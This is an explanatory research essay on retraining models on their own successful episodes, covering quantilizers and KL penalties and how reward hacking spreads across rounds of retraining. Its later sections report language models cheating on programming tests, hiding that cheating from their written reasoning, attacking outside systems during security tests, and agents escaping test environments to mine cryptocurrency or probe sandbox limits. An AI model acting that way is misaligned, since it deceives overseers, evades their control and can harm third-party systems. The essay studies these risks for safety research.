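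Negative examples can teach a model what to avoid, but they cannot explain the gap between the two versions in the summarisation experiment, because both trained on good and bad summaries. Treating all of the model's own answers as bad does not help either. Swamy and colleagues proved that one version of this idea, which contrasts human answers with the model's, makes the same average update as plain imitation of the human answers.

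The chess study tested the explanation most directly, by comparing training on the same attempts with and without the failures. Including the failures brought no measurable benefit. This is less surprising given that, in theory, with unlimited data and β = 1, a model asked for positive actions depends only on the actions labelled positive. Negative examples can then matter only indirectly, for instance by improving the value network that assigns the labels. RECAP outperformed AWR, which largely ignores negative examples. This suggests that such examples help in practice, but the two methods also started from different models.

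**Judging is easier than producing.** Swamy and colleagues favour this explanation. Checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than finding the route, which requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model may learn more from the same limited comparisons than a language model trained on them directly. Training the language model against the reward model then rules out many policies that fit the comparisons but make little sense as ways to earn reward. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the language model.

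They also looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. Judging a two-word summary is about as hard as producing one, and on this task online training improved the win rate by at most about one point. They then scored full-length summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no gain here, but a second pass of offline training did, so the model had not reached its limit.

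The two-word test does not distinguish this account from coverage, because a two-word answer also gives the model almost no chance to reach unfamiliar states. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because the model still wrote and trained on its own full-length summaries, so we would expect some improvement from coverage alone. But a reward model that has to predict the human summary is probably inaccurate, and the result may show only that poor feedback does not help. Scoring each new summary with the real ROUGE-L metric instead of the learned reward model would test whether inaccurate feedback explains the result.

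The same explanation could account for part of RECAP's success, since recognising that a shirt is nearly folded should be easier than folding it. But RECAP's value network also learns from the real results of new attempts, which the reward model in the summarisation experiment never received. A robot experiment could separate the two contributions by collecting the same new attempts in two groups and updating the value network in only one.

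## What new risks does retraining on its own actions bring?

Under the convergence theorem of Douglas and colleagues, repeated retraining leads to the policy with the highest success rate. If cheating meets the success criterion more reliably than doing the task as intended, the theorem implies that retraining will teach the model to cheat.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. They proved that almost no imperfect substitute is unhackable when the agent may adopt any policy. Safety then depends on limiting which policies the agent can reach, for example by training it to imitate people.

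### Restraint copied from people

A 2022 post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, applies this idea to the Decision Transformer. Suppose people record themselves cleaning a room and never knock over a vase, because they know nobody wants it broken. A model trained on the recordings is unlikely to break a vase, even if the reward ignores vases. For the same reason, it is unlikely to deceive anyone or tamper with its score.

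The restraint that comes from imitating people also limits the model to roughly what the best people can do. Retraining removes that limit by replacing human episodes with the model's own. If the model breaks a vase in an episode that scores well, that episode becomes an example to imitate. After enough rounds, vase-breaking may be common in the training data and associated with high scores.

### Three ways to ask for reward

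How fast this happens depends on how the program asks for reward. The post distinguishes three methods:

- **A fixed target.** The program always requests the same satisfactory return.
- **A percentile.** The program requests a return in, for example, the top 5% of stored episodes, so the target rises as the model improves. The post favours this version, which is a form of *quantilizer*.
- **Exponential weighting.** The program favours each trajectory in proportion to exp(reward), so very high returns dominate.

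Jessica Taylor developed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an agent that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted set of demonstrations and picks at random from the top fraction q, so it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did.

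Exponential weighting is equivalent to a common way of fine-tuning language models, which maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original policy π₀:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a whole trajectory, r(x) is its return, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived the best policy for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents. Define

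π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(x) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. With β = 1, π* is the post's exponential weighting.

A commenter on the post points out that this weighting, like a high target return, favors lucky outcomes. In a stochastic environment, a model that follows π* acts as if good luck were certain.

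### How fast a hack spreads

Suppose a model gets a return of 5 in 90% of its episodes and 10 in another 10%, and in one episode in 10,000 it cheats and gets 20. In each round, the model runs many episodes and then fits the selected ones exactly. The table shows how often it cheats.

| Round | Exactly 10 | 10 or more | Top 5% | exp(r/5) | exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
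| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 4% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.1% | 80% | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 100% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The fixed targets are safest here, but they also stop the model from improving beyond 10. Their safety depends on cheating overshooting the target, and a second commenter objects that a model with enough control over its score could cheat to get exactly the requested number. If honest attempts reach 10 only half the time and cheating always does, the odds of cheating double each round after the first. The Online Decision Transformer's fixed target gives little protection because it is twice an expert's return.

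Repeated retraining weakens the other two methods. A quantilizer's limit of 1/q becomes 1/q² after two rounds and 1/q³ after three. With exponential weighting, k rounds at strength β have the same effect as one round at β/k, so five rounds of weighting by exp(r/5) match one round of weighting by exp(r). To keep the original limit, the program has to measure how far each new policy departs from the original policy rather than from the latest one.

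The same commenter also expected a capable model to switch to cheating after cheating had worked once, because it could learn how the environment works and plan accordingly. The post's author replied that an Online Decision Transformer trains on a store of past episodes. If the model cheated in one of 10,000 stored episodes, that episode is only one of the 500 in the top 5%, so a model that fits the store will rarely repeat it.

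The reply is right about the training rule, but the delay is short. If the model retrains on the store after every new episode, it repeats the hack after about 500 episodes on average. Each repetition makes the next more likely, and after about 3,400 episodes every example in the top 5% is a hack, although two-thirds of the store is still old data.

A model may also get the idea of reward hacking from its training data, rather than finding a hack by chance. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which some documents that discussed reward hacking, without demonstrating it, made a language model hack more often, while others made it hack less. Human data can therefore encourage reward hacking as well as discourage it.

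Russo gives a reason to expect imitating successes to be more cautious than using a KL penalty. Under a fixed limit on the policy change, an action with a small original probability δ can reach a probability of at most on the order of √δ if the change is measured as in success conditioning, and 1/log(1/δ) if it is measured by KL. For a one-in-10,000 action, these are about 1% and 11%, ignoring constant factors. But success conditioning has no fixed limit, because the data determine how far the policy moves. If only the hack meets the criterion, as with a target of 20 in the example, one round raises its probability to 100%.

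### Would the proposed safeguards work?

The post suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human recordings. This does little if the program then selects episodes by return. In the top 5% example, suppose half of the stored episodes always come from people who never cheat. Most of those episodes score too low for the model to imitate when given a high target. Cheating grows tenfold per round instead of twentyfold, and still reaches 100% in the fourth round.

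The safeguard is stronger if half of the examples for each request must come from humans, because cheating then can't exceed 50%. But expert recordings also preserve part of the auto-suggestive delusion, as they did in the box game.

People could also penalise the first signs of cheating. In the top-5% example, a reviewer who checks 100 episodes after the first round has an 18% chance of seeing the model cheat. The chance rises to 98% after the second round, but by the third the model cheats in most episodes. Reviewers would need to pause retraining between rounds and recognise the cheating when they see it.

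*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance from the original. The penalty can increase the substitute reward at that distance, but not the true reward.

Douglas and colleagues suggest a more unusual safeguard, leaving delusion and incoherence in place. A developer could design the training data so that a powerful model wrongly predicts what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. They did not test this, and a model that makes such errors could also cause accidents.

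### Have researchers run the proposed experiments?

The post proposed retraining a model in small grid worlds, on summarisation with a frozen reward model, and on the Atari game Qbert, which has a known exploit for unlimited points. The tests were meant to show when cheating appears and whether it spreads slowly enough for people to intervene. No one appears to have published results from these tests with an Online Decision Transformer.

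The closest equivalent is an older, entirely offline study, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Carey (2019) collected human play for three games and gave the learners a flawed reward. In Hopper, for example, the reward was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true goal was to keep hopping forward. A conventional reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over.

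In all three games, quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the agents that maximised the flawed reward. They beat plain imitation only on Hopper, where imitating the top 1% of episodes was clearly better than imitating all of them, but milder selection barely helped. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) also found that quantilizing often led to higher true reward in grid worlds where some states gave false rewards.

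Carey restates Taylor's guarantee for cases where the flawed reward can only overestimate performance:

true performance ≥ measured performance − k/q

Here k is the average hidden harm in the demonstrations. If people cause 0.1 points of hidden harm per episode, imitating their top 10% can cause up to 1 point. A second round of the same selection would raise that limit to 10 points. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails, and that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build its successors as quantilizers.

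### Reward hacking in language models

The recent evidence comes from language models trained online with reward gradients. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests. During training, the model deceived more often in tasks involving tools, while a comparison model did so less often.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. The prompts described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. Training used three KL penalty settings, including no penalty, and all four models learned to cheat under most of them. Under the strongest penalty, one model more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would make the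 cheating harder for a reviewer to notice.

In a larger-scale test of this at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model in 80 environments they knew to be hackable, as described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to obtain answers, which its starting version never did. Yet it appeared well behaved in tests without an obvious grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily miss the change.

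Other results give less reason to worry. When Golechha and colleagues taught their models about the loopholes through documents instead of prompts, two of the four never learned to cheat. Cheating also did not consistently lead to wider misconduct, and one model stopped using a hack it had learned. Anthropic found that *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, did not become more common during the training runs it checked. Newer models generally did it less, and the company's experiments suggest that additional alignment training helped.

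None of these studies used a Decision Transformer's supervised loss. But success conditioning follows the reward gradient if the program collects new episodes after every small update. Any safety advantage of supervised retraining therefore depends on how it is done. The language-model results are still relevant, although they don't measure that advantage.

### The cost of trying things out

The model doesn't act during offline training, so it can't damage anything. Retraining on its own actions requires letting it act before anyone knows how well it will behave. If a robot damages something once in 1,000 episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes will cause about ten accidents. Good pretraining lowers that rate, but the Online Decision Transformer needs some randomness in its actions to keep improving, and random actions can cause accidents.

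Some failures are unavoidable because the method learns from them. A model that acts as if every box holds a prize has to open one and find a frog before retraining can correct it. When the model controls a real machine or deals with a real customer, such failures can cause harm. If the reward doesn't account for that harm, the episode may be labelled a success.

Running agents on isolated test computers reduces the danger only if the agents can't get out. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an agent from a lab linked to Alibaba, left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that reached the internet from restricted environments during training. In one training run, agents tried more often to find hidden files and probe the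 system's limits, and training reinforced this behavior. A model partly derived from that run later broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation.
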